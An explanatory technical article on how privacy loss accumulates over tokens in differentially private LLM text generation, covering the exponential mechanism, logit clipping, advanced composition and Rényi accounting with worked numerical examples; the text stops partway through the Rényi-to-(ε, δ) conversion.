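# How privacy loss adds up over generated tokens: advanced composition and Rényi accounting

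## Generating text with one private choice per token

A computation on personal data is differentially private if each possible output is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is in the data. This standard applies to counts and averages, and researchers have recently extended it to text generated by large language models. For instance, a hospital might want invented discharge notes that resemble its real ones so that outside developers can test software on them. If the hospital puts real notes in a model's prompt and asks for similar ones, the model may copy details about real patients. Removing names first gives limited protection, because an outsider who knows a few facts about a patient can often work out which note is theirs.

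One family of methods leaves the model unchanged and randomises its output. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and these methods choose each token with enough randomness that no single record has much effect on the choice. Each choice still reveals a little about the records. The protection for a whole text depends on how these small leaks add up, and for a long text, different ways of adding them can give totals that differ by a factor of ten.

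### What the guarantee covers

Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives an example of figures that are harmless separately but reveal private information together. An employer that pays for its staff's health care may receive a regular count of employees in prenatal care. A single count exposes nobody, but if the count goes up by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is pregnant. Adding random noise to each count would obscure the difference, and differential privacy is a way to measure how much the noise obscures it.

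The formal definition compares neighbouring datasets, meaning two datasets that match except that one of them contains a single extra record. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε limits how far one record can shift the odds. If δ = 0, an observer who starts out 50% sure that a certain record is in the data can be at most 52.5% sure after seeing the output when ε is 0.1, 73% sure when ε is 1, and 99.995% sure when ε is 10. Roughly, the bound on the odds may fail with probability δ. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey of private synthetic data, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe ε below ten as a reasonable choice and ε below one as strong. They set δ below one divided by the number of records.

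The privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record, which the literature calls the unit of privacy. If the unit is one clinical note and a patient has several notes in the file, the patient gets less protection than the stated ε suggests. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of someone with two accounts in a system that protects each account at ε = 1, whose effective ε is about 2. Some authors also define neighbouring datasets differently, by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one. That definition is about twice as demanding for the same ε, so ε values from different papers are not always comparable. Below, neighbours differ by one added or removed record, except where a source uses another definition.

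Differential privacy also holds under post-processing. Anyone can edit, summarise or publish a private procedure's output, or train another model on it, and the guarantee does not change as long as they do not go back to the original records.

The useful quantity for adding up leaks is the privacy loss, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the observed output's probability with the record in the data and its probability without the record. Suppose the system writes "insulin" in a synthetic note with probability 0.22 if a certain patient's record is present and 0.20 if it is absent. If "insulin" comes up, the loss is ln(0.22/0.20), or about 0.095. If something else comes up, the loss is ln(0.78/0.80), or about −0.025, which is weak evidence that the record is absent. The loss is therefore random. With the record present, it averages only about 0.001, far below its maximum of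 0.095, and that gap becomes important once there are many tokens. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their losses add, and two tokens with a loss of 0.095 each give a total loss of 0.19.

### The loop

In *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, Dwork and Feldman (2018) posed the problem of protecting a model's individual predictions instead of the model itself. Their baseline trained several models on disjoint parts of the data and combined their predictions by a private rule. Text generators use this scheme by treating each token as a prediction, and several put the sensitive records in prompts instead of training models on them.

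Suppose the hospital has a batch of a hundred notes. The system writes a hundred prompts, each with one note and the same request for a similar note. For each prompt, the model computes a score, known as a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The system merges the hundred lists of scores into one, makes a private random choice of one token from it, and appends that token to all hundred prompts. It then repeats the process until it chooses a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a maximum length. At each step, each note influences only one of the hundred lists, so a modest amount of randomness can hide its influence.

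Tang, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation*, drew a fresh random sample of records for every token and split it into disjoint subsets, with one prompt for each. In one version, they added Gaussian noise to the combined probabilities and chose the token with the largest result. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, kept the same batch of prompts for a whole synthetic example, which lets the model reuse most of its earlier computation. They also found a way to generate some tokens without adding to the privacy loss. DP-OPT, which writes prompts privately, chooses among the tokens that are most popular across the separate predictions. SubMix, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes it, uses models fine-tuned on disjoint parts of a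 private corpus instead of prompts, and blends their next-token distribution with that of a public model.

### Why ordinary sampling can be private

Language models already choose tokens at random, and under two conditions their usual way of choosing is a standard tool of differential privacy, so the choice can be private without added noise.

The tool is the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007. It needs a score q(D, y) for each candidate y, computed from the data D, and it needs to know the sensitivity Δ, the most that any candidate's score can change between neighbouring datasets. It then picks y with probability

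Pr[y] = exp(ε · q(D, y) / 2Δ) / Σ exp(ε · q(D, y′) / 2Δ),

where the sum runs over all candidates y′. Why this satisfies ε-differential privacy takes only a line or two to see. Remove one record, and every score moves by at most Δ, so the top of the fraction changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Each term of the sum at the bottom also changes by at most e^(ε/2). Together they change the probability by at most e^ε, and δ is zero.

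A language model picks its next token by softmax sampling, which gives token y a probability proportional to exp(z_y / τ), where z_y is the token's logit and τ is the temperature. Raising the temperature makes the choice less predictable. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that this is the same formula as the exponential mechanism with the logit as the score and ε = 2Δ/τ, where Δ is the sensitivity of the logits.

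The missing piece is Δ. Raw logits have no fixed limit, so one unusual record could in principle move a score by any amount. Amin and colleagues therefore clip each prompt's logits into a range from −c to c and average them over the batch. They divide by a fixed number s, the expected batch size, so that removing a prompt simply deletes one term, and no entry of that term is larger than c/s in either direction. The sensitivity is c/s, and the cost of one token is

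ε0 = 2c / (sτ).

With c = 10, τ = 2 and s = 100, the privacy loss per token is 0.1. Amin and colleagues got good synthetic text at s = 250 with the same c and τ, which gives 0.04. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) sums the clipped logits instead of averaging them as others do, so its sensitivity is c. The mechanism is otherwise the same.

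Each way of lowering ε0 has a drawback. A larger batch requires more model runs per token. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, and when Amin and colleagues raised τ from 2 to 2.25, the text degenerated. They attributed this to the combination of clipping and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, because clipping slightly raises the probability of every nonsense token and there are many of them. A smaller c makes this worse. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) partly avoids the problem by computing the logits once without the sensitive text and clipping only the differences from those. This works because most of what a logit encodes is general knowledge of the language, which the model has without any private record. On medical notes, the differences had about a tenth of the spread of the raw logits, so a clipping range of about 1 could replace one of about 8, and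 the method needed about an eighth as many prompts for the same text quality and privacy.

Vinod and colleagues also show that the reported ε for the same algorithm differs by a factor of two depending on how neighbours are defined. In their main definition, a neighbour swaps one reference text for an empty one. The empty text still yields logits, so an entry can move from −c to c, and the sensitivity for a batch of B references is 2c/B. If the neighbour's logits are instead set to zero, the sensitivity is c/B.

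### Tokens that depend on earlier tokens

Each token the system picks is added to the prompts for the next one, so it affects every later list of scores. Steps that depend on earlier results in this way are called adaptive.

Each token depends on the earlier ones, but this hardly complicates the guarantee if we simply add up each token's privacy loss. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. For any fixed beginning, the next choice is an exponential mechanism with privacy loss at most ε0. The system has already released the beginning, so using it again reveals nothing new. Steinke gives the general condition that each adaptive step must satisfy its privacy bound for every possible value of the earlier outputs. Clipping ensures this because it keeps values between −c and c whatever the prompts contain.

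The length of a text can leak information too. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* shows this with methods that rewrite a document by replacing each word with a noisy substitute, so the output always has as many words as the input. A ten-word output then has probability 1 if the document has ten words and 0 if it has twelve, so no finite ε suffices unless δ is 1. When text is generated token by token, the end-of-text token is part of the vocabulary, and the system clips and averages its logit like any other. The decision to stop is therefore a private choice with the same ε0, and the sum over tokens already includes it. A maximum length is harmless if it is set without looking at the records, but a guarantee stated before the run must count that maximum number of tokens, even if the text ends early.

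### Adding the costs

The simplest bound on the total privacy loss comes from multiplying the probabilities of the choices. If removing a record changes each of m probabilities by at most a factor of e^ε0, it changes their product by at most a factor of e^(m·ε0). Under this rule, called basic composition, m private choices have a total privacy loss of at most m·ε0, and if each has a failure probability δ0, those add up to m·δ0. Steinke uses Laplace noise, another standard mechanism, to show that the m·ε0 bound cannot be improved in general while δ stays at zero, because some outputs reach it exactly.

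Several early private text generators added up per-token losses this way, and their totals were very large. *ER-AE* (Bo, Fung and colleagues, 2019) rewrites a document to disguise its author. Its privacy loss for a text of l tokens is bounded by (ε + ln s) · l, where s is the number of candidate tokens. With 20,000 candidates, ln s is about 9.9, so the bound for a twenty-token sentence is at least 198 however small ε is. Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*, mixed the model's next-token distribution with a uniform one over a vocabulary of about 150,000. They found the model unusable at a total ε of 50 or less. By their formula, giving the model's own distribution a weight of one fifth produces a loss of about 10.5 per token, so a total ε of 50 covers fewer than five tokens.

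*Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (2023) bounds the privacy loss of a model that paraphrases a private document, with logits between b1 and b2 and a temperature T. The proof gives a bound of 2n(b2 − b1)/T for n tokens. The printed theorem omits the factor of 2, which is needed because changing the document can change both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax.

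The length of the text only partly explains these numbers. The two rewriting systems treat each document as a separate dataset, so any two documents are neighbours and there is nothing to average over. With s = 1, and c = 10 and τ = 2 as before, the formula gives ε0 = 10 for a single token. Spreading the records over a hundred prompts reduces ε0 to 0.1, but the total privacy loss still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

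### Paying once or paying per token

The main alternative is to train a model privately. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each training example can affect each update of the model and adds noise to the update. The finished model satisfies differential privacy, and by post-processing, generating any amount of text from it adds no further privacy loss. Private prediction, the approach used in the token loop, protects only a limited number of outputs and gives no guarantee for the underlying model.

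van der Maaten (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, compared the two approaches for simple classifiers of handwritten digits, at ε = 1. With δ = 0, a private vote among separately trained models did better than the other prediction method when it had few queries to answer, but a private training method overtook it at around 80 predictions. With δ = 10^-5, two of the training methods matched or beat the vote at every number of predictions. A digit classifier is a long way from a language model, and the exact crossover probably does not carry over. Still, 80 predictions in a text generator is a short paragraph.

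Private prediction's main advantages are convenience and its performance on small datasets. In *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference*, Bie and Syed (2025) put the time to a first synthetic example at minutes for private prediction and hours for private fine-tuning, which is further private training of an existing model. Amin and colleagues found that fine-tuning gave better synthetic data when there were many records, but private prediction did better on a subset of 1,024 news articles. At ε = 1, another model given sixteen synthetic examples classified news with 80.1% accuracy when the examples came from private prediction and 68.1% when they came from the fine-tuned model. The two generators were different models (Gemma 2B and LaMDA 8B), so part of the gap may have nothing to do with privacy.

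A small amount of text can also be generated privately and then reused. Tang and colleagues generated four short examples and put them in the prompt for all later questions, which added no privacy loss however many questions followed. On a question-classification test at ε = 1, this gave 50.7% accuracy, against 35.4% with no examples. Some of the gain did not require private records, since examples that the model invented from the instruction alone reached 45.7%.

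### A running example

The comparison below assumes that the exponential mechanism chooses every token privately with ε0 = 0.1 and δ0 = 0, as with a hundred prompts, c = 10 and τ = 2. The total δ is 10^-6, which is small enough for a dataset of a few hundred thousand records and is also the value Steinke uses when he compares ways of composing steps of 0.1. The number of private choices, m, is 10, 100 or 1,000. The plain sums, which need no δ, are as follows.

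| Tokens (m) | Total ε by basic composition | Most an observer can learn, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 73% sure |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% sure |
| 1,000 | 100 | certain, for all practical purposes |

If each token has an ε of 0.1, simply adding the losses gives a total ε of 1 after ten tokens, which is less than a sentence in many clinical notes. After a hundred tokens, about a paragraph, the total is 10, which Ponomareva and colleagues treat as the upper end of the reasonable range. After a thousand tokens, a page or two, the bound allows one record to change the probability of the text by a factor of up to e^100, or about 10^43, so it provides no meaningful protection.

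## Advanced composition and the square root of m

The plain sum m·ε0 counts every token at its maximum loss. For a text of a hundred tokens, the loss is that large only if every token is the strongest possible evidence that a certain patient's record is present. Steinke shows that a step reaches its maximum loss with probability at most 1/(1 + e^-ε0), or about 0.525 when ε0 is 0.1. All hundred tokens therefore reach it with probability at most 0.525^100, or about 10^-28. In a typical text, some losses are positive and others negative, and they largely cancel.

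A guarantee with δ = 0 has to hold even for the one text in 10^28, but a small positive δ allows such texts to be left out, which makes the total ε much lower for long texts. Advanced composition is the standard theorem for calculating the reduction.

### The statement

In 2010, Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, needed to total the cost of an algorithm that queries the same private records over many rounds. Earlier work by Dinur, Dwork and Nissim had found that the cost of some particular mechanisms grows with the square root of the number of steps. The 2010 theorem extends this to all of them. If each of m steps satisfies (ε0, δ0)-differential privacy, then for any δ′ > 0 the m steps together satisfy (ε, mδ0 + δ′)-differential privacy, where

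ε = ε0 · √(2m · ln(1/δ′)) + m · ε0 · (e^ε0 − 1).

The first part of the formula, called the deviation term below, grows with √m, and the second part, called the mean term, grows with m.

Advanced composition allows the steps to be adaptive. In Dwork and colleagues' model, an adversary sees every earlier output before choosing the next private procedure, and can even switch to a different pair of neighbouring databases. Generating text is a mild case, since the records stay fixed and only the prompts change. This generality also means that m counts every private choice made from the same records, so ten synthetic notes of a hundred tokens count the same as one note of a thousand. Dwork and colleagues define neighbours as databases that differ by a replaced row, but the proof only compares two output distributions, so it also holds when neighbours differ by an added or removed record.

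The analyst chooses δ′, and a smaller value raises the total ε only a little, because δ′ enters the bound through the square root of a logarithm. With ε0 = 0.1 and a hundred tokens, the theorem gives a total ε of 6.3 at δ′ = 10^-6 and 8.5 at δ′ = 10^-12, so making the failure probability a million times smaller raises ε by about a third.

### From an unlikely loss to a guarantee

The proof bounds the total privacy loss of a text, except with probability δ′. Take two neighbouring datasets D and D′, and suppose the system generates its text from D. The loss of the i-th token is

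ℓ_i = ln( Pr[y_i | y_1, …, y_(i−1), D] / Pr[y_i | y_1, …, y_(i−1), D′] ).

In the lecture notes *Advanced Composition*, Smith (2025) writes the loss of the whole text as the sum L = ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_m.

Suppose L exceeds ε with probability at most δ′. In any set S of texts, those with a loss of at most ε are at most e^ε times as likely under D as under D′, and the others have a combined probability of at most δ′ under D. Adding these two bounds gives the inequality that defines (ε, δ′)-differential privacy. The argument holds whichever dataset contains the extra record.

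The remaining step is to find how large L can become. L varies around a small average.

### The average loss is of order ε0²

A single token's loss lies between −ε0 and ε0. It cannot always equal ε0, because every token would then be e^ε0 times as likely with the record as without it, and the probabilities would add up to more than 1. If a record makes some tokens more likely, it must make others less likely, and the positive and negative losses nearly balance.

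Dwork and colleagues make this precise with a lemma: the average loss is at most ε0(e^ε0 − 1). A short calculation gives the bound. Write p(y) and q(y) for the probabilities of token y with the two datasets. The average loss is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over all tokens. The same average with the datasets swapped, the sum of q · ln(q/p), is never negative, so adding it can only raise the total:

average loss ≤ Σ (p − q) · ln(p/q).

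Each logarithm is at most ε0 in absolute value. For each token, the gap between p and q is at most (e^ε0 − 1) times the smaller of the two, and these smaller values sum to at most 1 over the vocabulary. Multiplying these bounds gives the lemma. For ε0 = 0.1, the average loss is at most 0.0105, about a tenth of the maximum loss.

The calculation gives away roughly a factor of two, because the swapped average that it adds is about as large as the one it is meant to bound. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, and Smith both use the sharper value

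ε0 · (e^ε0 − 1)/(e^ε0 + 1) = ε0 · tanh(ε0/2),

which is 0.0050 for ε0 = 0.1. This is the average loss of randomised response, a procedure that reports a yes-or-no answer truthfully with probability e^ε0/(e^ε0 + 1) and otherwise reports the opposite. Its loss is always either ε0 or −ε0. Smith shows that randomised response is the worst case: for any two neighbouring datasets, one can reproduce a private choice with δ0 = 0 by applying randomised response to the question "is this the dataset with the record?" and then processing the answer without looking at the data again. Such processing cannot raise the average loss, so no private choice of a token has a higher one. Steinke reaches the slightly larger bound of ε0²/2 by another route. For small ε0 the two are almost identical.

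### The variation grows with √m

Each generated token depends on the ones before it, so the proof uses an inequality for adaptive sums to bound how far L can stray from its average. If the tokens were independent, textbook results on sums of independent quantities would be enough.

X_i is the i-th token's loss minus its average given the text so far. It averages zero whatever the earlier tokens were, so the running total of the X_i is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler can change the bets in response to past results, but each bet still has an average gain of zero. Azuma's inequality bounds the probability that a martingale with bounded steps drifts far from its starting value.

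*Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* (2020) gives a compact proof for sums of this kind. Given the earlier tokens, X_i averages zero and lies in an interval of width 2ε0. A standard result called Hoeffding's lemma then states that, for any λ > 0, the average of e^(λX_i) is at most e^(λ²ε0²/2). This holds after every possible beginning of the text, so the bounds multiply, and the average of e^(λ(X_1 + … + X_m)) is at most e^(λ²mε0²/2). A positive quantity with a small average can only rarely be large. The chance that the sum reaches t is therefore at most e^(λ²mε0²/2 − λt), and choosing λ = t/(mε0²) makes this as small as possible:

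Pr[X_1 + … + X_m ≥ t] ≤ e^(−t²/(2mε0²)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ′ and solving for t gives the deviation term, t = ε0√(2m · ln(1/δ′)). The average privacy losses of the m tokens add up to at most m · ε0(e^ε0 − 1), the mean term. This completes the proof for δ0 = 0.

The square root appears because the variances of the tokens' losses add. Each token's loss has a standard deviation of at most ε0, so the total has a standard deviation of at most ε0√m. In the running example, this is 1 for a hundred tokens, while the plain sum is 10. The factor √(2 · ln(1/δ′)) is the number of standard deviations the guarantee has to cover, which is 5.26 for δ′ = 10^-6. If the total loss were exactly normal, 4.75 would be enough, so using a general inequality makes the factor about a tenth larger.

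When δ0 is positive, the per-token bound on the loss can fail. For each step, Dwork and colleagues set aside an event of probability δ0, outside which the loss stays within ε0. Over m steps, these events add mδ0 to the total failure probability. These failures can be much worse than the ones δ′ accounts for, in which the loss exceeds the advanced composition bound. Smith gives the example of a mechanism that publishes a person's raw data with probability δ0, and when it does, the privacy loss is infinite. When δ0 = 0, a text that exceeds the advanced composition bound still has a loss of at most m·ε0. The hundred-token text in the running example satisfies both (6.3, 10^-6)-differential privacy and (10, 0)-differential privacy.

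The theorem also requires m to be fixed in advance, so a text that ends early gets the same privacy loss bound as one of the maximum length. An operator who wants to report a smaller total for a shorter text needs a bound that is valid at every length simultaneously. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) proves bounds of this kind, called privacy odometers, using martingale inequalities that hold at all times simultaneously. Because one failure probability must cover every possible stopping point, these bounds are unavoidably somewhat loose at most lengths.

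### Three ranges of length

The table applies the theorem to the running example, with ε0 = 0.1, δ0 = 0 and δ′ = 10^-6. Its last column replaces the mean term with the sharper m · ε0 · tanh(ε0/2).

| Tokens (m) | Plain sum | Deviation term | Mean term | Advanced composition | With the sharper mean term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.66 | 0.11 | 1.77 | 1.71 |
| 35 | 3.5 | 3.11 | 0.37 | 3.48 | 3.28 |
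| 100 | 10 | 5.26 | 1.05 | 6.31 | 5.76 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 16.62 | 10.52 | 27.14 | 21.62 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 26.28 | 26.29 | 52.58 | 38.77 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 52.57 | 105.17 | 157.74 | 102.52 |

For short texts the plain sum is smaller. At ten tokens it gives a total ε of 1 with no failure probability, while advanced composition gives about 1.8 and needs δ′ as well. The theorem allows for a deviation of 5.26 standard deviations, and ten losses of at most 0.1 cannot add up to that much. Both bounds are valid, so an analyst can simply report the smaller one, and Steinke's version of the theorem includes this minimum. Advanced composition first beats the plain sum at 35 tokens. In general this happens once m exceeds

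2 · ln(1/δ′) / (2 − e^ε0)².

The denominator is at most 1, so however small ε0 is, the theorem cannot improve on basic composition until m exceeds 2 · ln(1/δ′). For δ′ = 10^-6, that is about 28 tokens.

Between 35 and a few hundred tokens, the deviation term makes up most of the total, and ε grows roughly with √m. At a hundred tokens, advanced composition reduces ε from 10 to 6.3. An observer who starts out 50% sure that a record is present can then be at most 99.8% sure after reading the text, apart from the small allowance for δ′. This guarantee is still weak, but it is now clearly within the range that Ponomareva and colleagues call reasonable.

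The mean term matters more in longer texts. It is only 1 of the 6.3 at a hundred tokens, but it grows in proportion to m and equals the deviation term near 2,500 tokens. The total therefore shifts gradually from square-root growth toward linear growth. Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens multiplies it by 4.3, compared with 3.2 for pure square-root growth, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by 5.8. For very long texts, the total approaches e^ε0 − 1 times the plain sum, or about a tenth of it in this example. The sharper mean term lowers this fraction to a twentieth and moves the crossing point to about 11,000 tokens.

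Growth with √m has a counterpart when ε varies between tokens. Kairouz and colleagues and Steinke give versions of the theorem in which the sum of the squared ε values replaces mε0². One token with an ε of 1 adds as much to that sum as a hundred tokens with an ε of 0.1. In the plain sum, it counts for only ten. A system that uses a small ε for most tokens but occasionally a large one can lose much of the benefit of advanced composition.

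### The limit at ε0 = ln 2

The mean term is the plain sum multiplied by (e^ε0 − 1), which equals 1 when ε0 is ln 2, about 0.69. For any ε0 of ln 2 or more, the mean term alone is at least as large as the plain sum. The deviation term adds to it, so the 2010 form of the theorem gives a larger total than simple addition at every length.

The square-root range disappears at an even smaller ε0 of ln 1.5 (about 0.41). Above that value, the theorem can beat the plain sum only for texts so long that the mean term exceeds the deviation term.

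The sharper mean term removes the limit. Its factor, tanh(ε0/2), is always below 1, so the total is smaller than the plain sum once the text is long enough, though it may have to be very long. The next table shows the number of tokens at which each form of the theorem first gives a smaller total than the plain sum, with δ′ = 10^-6.

| ε0 per token | 2010 form | With the sharper mean term |
|---|---|---|
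| 0.04 | 31 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 35 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 224 | 49 |
| 0.8 | never | 72 |
| 1.8 | never | 344 |

With the clipping range and temperature of the running example, the 2010 form doesn't help with fewer than 15 prompts. With 250 prompts (ε0 = 0.04), it helps once the output is about a sentence long.

Published systems do use values above the limit. *DP-OPT* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system for writing prompts privately, used an ε0 of 0.8 in two of its four experiments and 1.6 and 1.8 in the others, with a maximum length of 50 tokens. At ε0 = 0.8 and 50 tokens, with δ′ = 10^-6, the plain sum is 40, while the 2010 form gives 79 and the version with the sharper mean term gives 45. Advanced composition, applied directly to the stated ε0, would therefore not have helped. All three figures overstate DP-OPT's actual privacy loss, because each step also draws a fresh random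 sample of the records, which lowers the loss per token.

### What the shorthand hides

Papers often shorten the theorem to ε = O(√(m · log(1/δ′)) · ε0). Hong and colleagues use this form with m as the number of tokens that DP-OPT generates, but they stress that it is "only used for illustrating the asymptotic growth rate". They compute the actual privacy loss with a numerical accountant based on Rényi differential privacy, which gives a much smaller total.

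The O-notation leaves out constant factors, so putting numbers into it gives a total too small to be a guarantee under this theorem. For a hundred tokens in the running example, the expression inside the brackets equals 3.7, while the theorem gives 6.3. Part of the difference is a factor of √2.

The rest of the difference is the mean term, which the shorthand drops. Dropping it is valid only when ε0 is small compared with 1/√m. Dwork and colleagues attach the condition m < 1/ε0² to the older square-root results, and Smith derives the shorthand for the same range, in which the final ε is around 1 or less. The condition allows a hundred tokens at ε0 = 0.1, one at ε0 = 0.8, and none at ε0 = 1.8. For 50 tokens at ε0 = 1.8, the full 2010 formula gives 521, while the bracketed expression gives 47, which incorrectly implies that advanced composition cuts the plain sum of 90 almost in half.

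The shorthand also covers only ε. The failure probability mδ0 + δ′ grows linearly with the number of tokens whenever δ0 is positive, so a long text can reach the limit on δ while ε is still acceptable.

### What the theorem does not use

The theorem depends on the mechanism only through ε0 and δ0, so its bound has to hold for the worst procedure with those parameters. That procedure is randomised response, whose loss is always at one extreme or the other. Few real mechanisms behave like this. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) describes how an analyst who knows the actual mechanism can use the distribution of its losses instead of only their limits.

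Some of the looseness comes from the proof, even for the worst-case mechanism. To turn a bound on unlikely losses into a guarantee, the proof counts toward δ the full probability of every text whose loss exceeds ε. Under the exact rule, which Steinke gives, a text with loss L > ε counts for only a fraction 1 − e^(ε−L) of its probability, so a text just over ε adds almost nothing. Kairouz and colleagues found the exact total for the worst mechanism with a given ε0 and δ0. Their result removes this looseness but must still cover randomised response at every step.

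For private text generation, the more important omission is a property of the exponential mechanism called bounded range. Removing one record changes each token's scaled score by at most ε0/2 in either direction, and it changes the normalising sum by a single factor that is the same for all tokens. For a given pair of datasets and given preceding text, the possible losses therefore lie in an interval of width ε0, whereas general differential privacy allows a width of 2ε0. The deviation term is proportional to this width, so the narrower interval reduces it.

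Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, use bounded range to replace the theorem's formula with

ε = m · ε0²/2 + ε0 · √(m · ln(1/δ′)/2).

The deviation term is half as large as before. In the running example, the total falls from 6.3 to 3.1 for a hundred tokens and from 27.1 to 13.3 for a thousand. For ten tokens it is 0.88, already below the plain sum of 1.

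A better analysis can improve the constants, but it cannot improve the square-root growth for general mechanisms. Steinke proves that when a differentially private algorithm answers many counting questions about the same records, its errors must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of questions, up to a limit. If privacy loss grew more slowly than √m in general, the algorithm could add less noise to each answer and make smaller errors than this result allows.

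## Rényi accounting: add the costs, convert once

Advanced composition describes each token's choice only by ε0 and δ0, so it has to allow for the worst mechanism with those parameters. Rényi accounting instead records a curve for each token that describes how large the privacy loss tends to be, adds the curves over the whole text, and converts the total into an (ε, δ) guarantee once, at the end. Software that does this is called a privacy accountant. In the running example, Rényi accounting lowers the total ε for a thousand tokens from 27.1 to about 8.85. Most of that reduction comes from describing each token's privacy loss more precisely.

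### A curve in place of one number

A token's privacy loss has an average and a maximum, and neither is enough on its own. The average ignores the rare texts that reveal the most, while the maximum treats every text as one of them. The Rényi divergence, which Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961 as a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, covers the range between the two. Let P be the output distribution with one dataset, Q the distribution with its neighbour, and L the privacy loss ln(P/Q). For any order α above 1,

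D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_P[e^((α−1)L)],

where E_P is the average over outputs drawn from P. The exponential gives large losses extra weight, and a higher α gives them more. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes the average loss. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the maximum loss, and it never decreases on the way from one to the other.

In the earlier example, a patient's record raises the probability of "insulin" from 0.20 to 0.22. The Rényi divergence is 0.0012 near order 1, 0.0025 at order 2, 0.015 at order 10, 0.080 at order 100 and 0.095 at infinity. A guarantee with δ = 0 uses only the value at infinity.

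*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) uses this divergence to define privacy. A procedure satisfies Rényi differential privacy (RDP) of order α with bound r if D_α is at most r for every pair of neighbouring datasets. At infinite order, this is ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0. At a finite order, the protection depends on how likely an event is. In Mironov's example, with order 10 and a bound of 0.1, an event with probability 0.5 on one dataset has a probability between 0.419 and 0.586 on a neighbouring one, while a one-in-a-million event can become about five times rarer or four times more common. A Rényi guarantee never allows an output that is possible with a record but impossible without it, whereas an (ε, δ) guarantee allows this with probability δ.

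A procedure usually satisfies a bound at every order, and for many procedures a single number describes the whole curve of bounds. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) defines zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) with parameter ρ as a divergence of at most ρα at every order α above 1. Adding Gaussian noise to a number fits this definition exactly, because its curve is a straight line with ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is the sensitivity and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For other procedures that satisfy the definition, the privacy loss behaves roughly like a normal quantity with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, or has thinner tails. Bun and Steinke adapted an earlier definition by Dwork and Rothblum, under which post-processing could slightly weaken the guarantee. Under zCDP it cannot, so editing a generated text leaves its ρ unchanged.

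### Why the curves add

Rényi bounds at the same order α add across tokens. Suppose two tokens have bounds r1 and r2 and privacy losses ℓ1 and ℓ2. The losses add, so e^((α−1)(ℓ1+ℓ2)) is a product of one factor for each token. The second token satisfies its bound whatever the first token was, so with the first token fixed, the average of the second factor is at most e^((α−1)r2). This limit does not depend on the first token, and the average of the first factor is at most e^((α−1)r1), so the average of the product is at most e^((α−1)(r1+r2)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives a Rényi bound of r1 + r2 for the pair.

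When the step is repeated m times, the m bounds add up. Mironov stresses that the second procedure may depend on the first one's output, as happens in text generation. As before, clipping ensures that each token's bound holds whatever text precedes it.

Rényi bounds can be added directly only if they have the same order. A bound at order 4 for one token can't be added directly to a bound at order 8 for the next, so an accountant keeps a separate running total for each order. If the steps are independent, the total divergence at each order is exactly the sum of the steps' divergences.

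This reasoning is close to the proof of advanced composition, which also multiplies averages of exponentials. Bun and Steinke remark that this proof, from 2010, essentially contains the ideas of concentrated differential privacy. The 2010 theorem uses the worst-case averages for a given ε0, whereas an accountant can use any values proved for the actual mechanism.

### The accountant as an algorithm

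The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a list of orders, for example 1.5, 2, 3 and so on up to 64, and a target δ. Set a total R(α) to zero for each order.
2. Each time the system makes a private choice from the records, look up that choice's bound r(α) at every order and add it to R(α).
3. When the system has finished all the text it will generate from these records, convert each R(α) into a value of ε at the target δ.
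4. Report the smallest of these values.

When all m tokens use the same mechanism, the second step multiplies the one-token Rényi bound at each order by m. Taking the minimum over orders in the last step is valid because each order gives a valid guarantee on its own, and the choice of order depends on the mechanism, not the records.

Rényi bounds can be added even when the steps differ. By contrast, Bun and Steinke point out that finding the best possible total for steps with different values of ε and δ is #P-hard, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist. Amin and colleagues rely on adding Rényi bounds because their system loses privacy in two ways. Each privately chosen token adds ½(c/(sτ))² to ρ for the choice itself and 2/(sσ)² for a noisy test of whether a prediction made without the records would have been good enough, where σ is the scale of the noise in the test. The total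 ρ is the sum of these two terms, multiplied by the number of private tokens.

### Converting the total to ε and δ

Any procedure for which the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, as in the proof of advanced composition. A Rényi bound limits the average of e^((α−1)L), and a positive quantity can only rarely be far above its average. The probability that the loss exceeds ε is therefore at most e^((α−1)(R(α)−ε)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives Mironov's conversion:

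ε = R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

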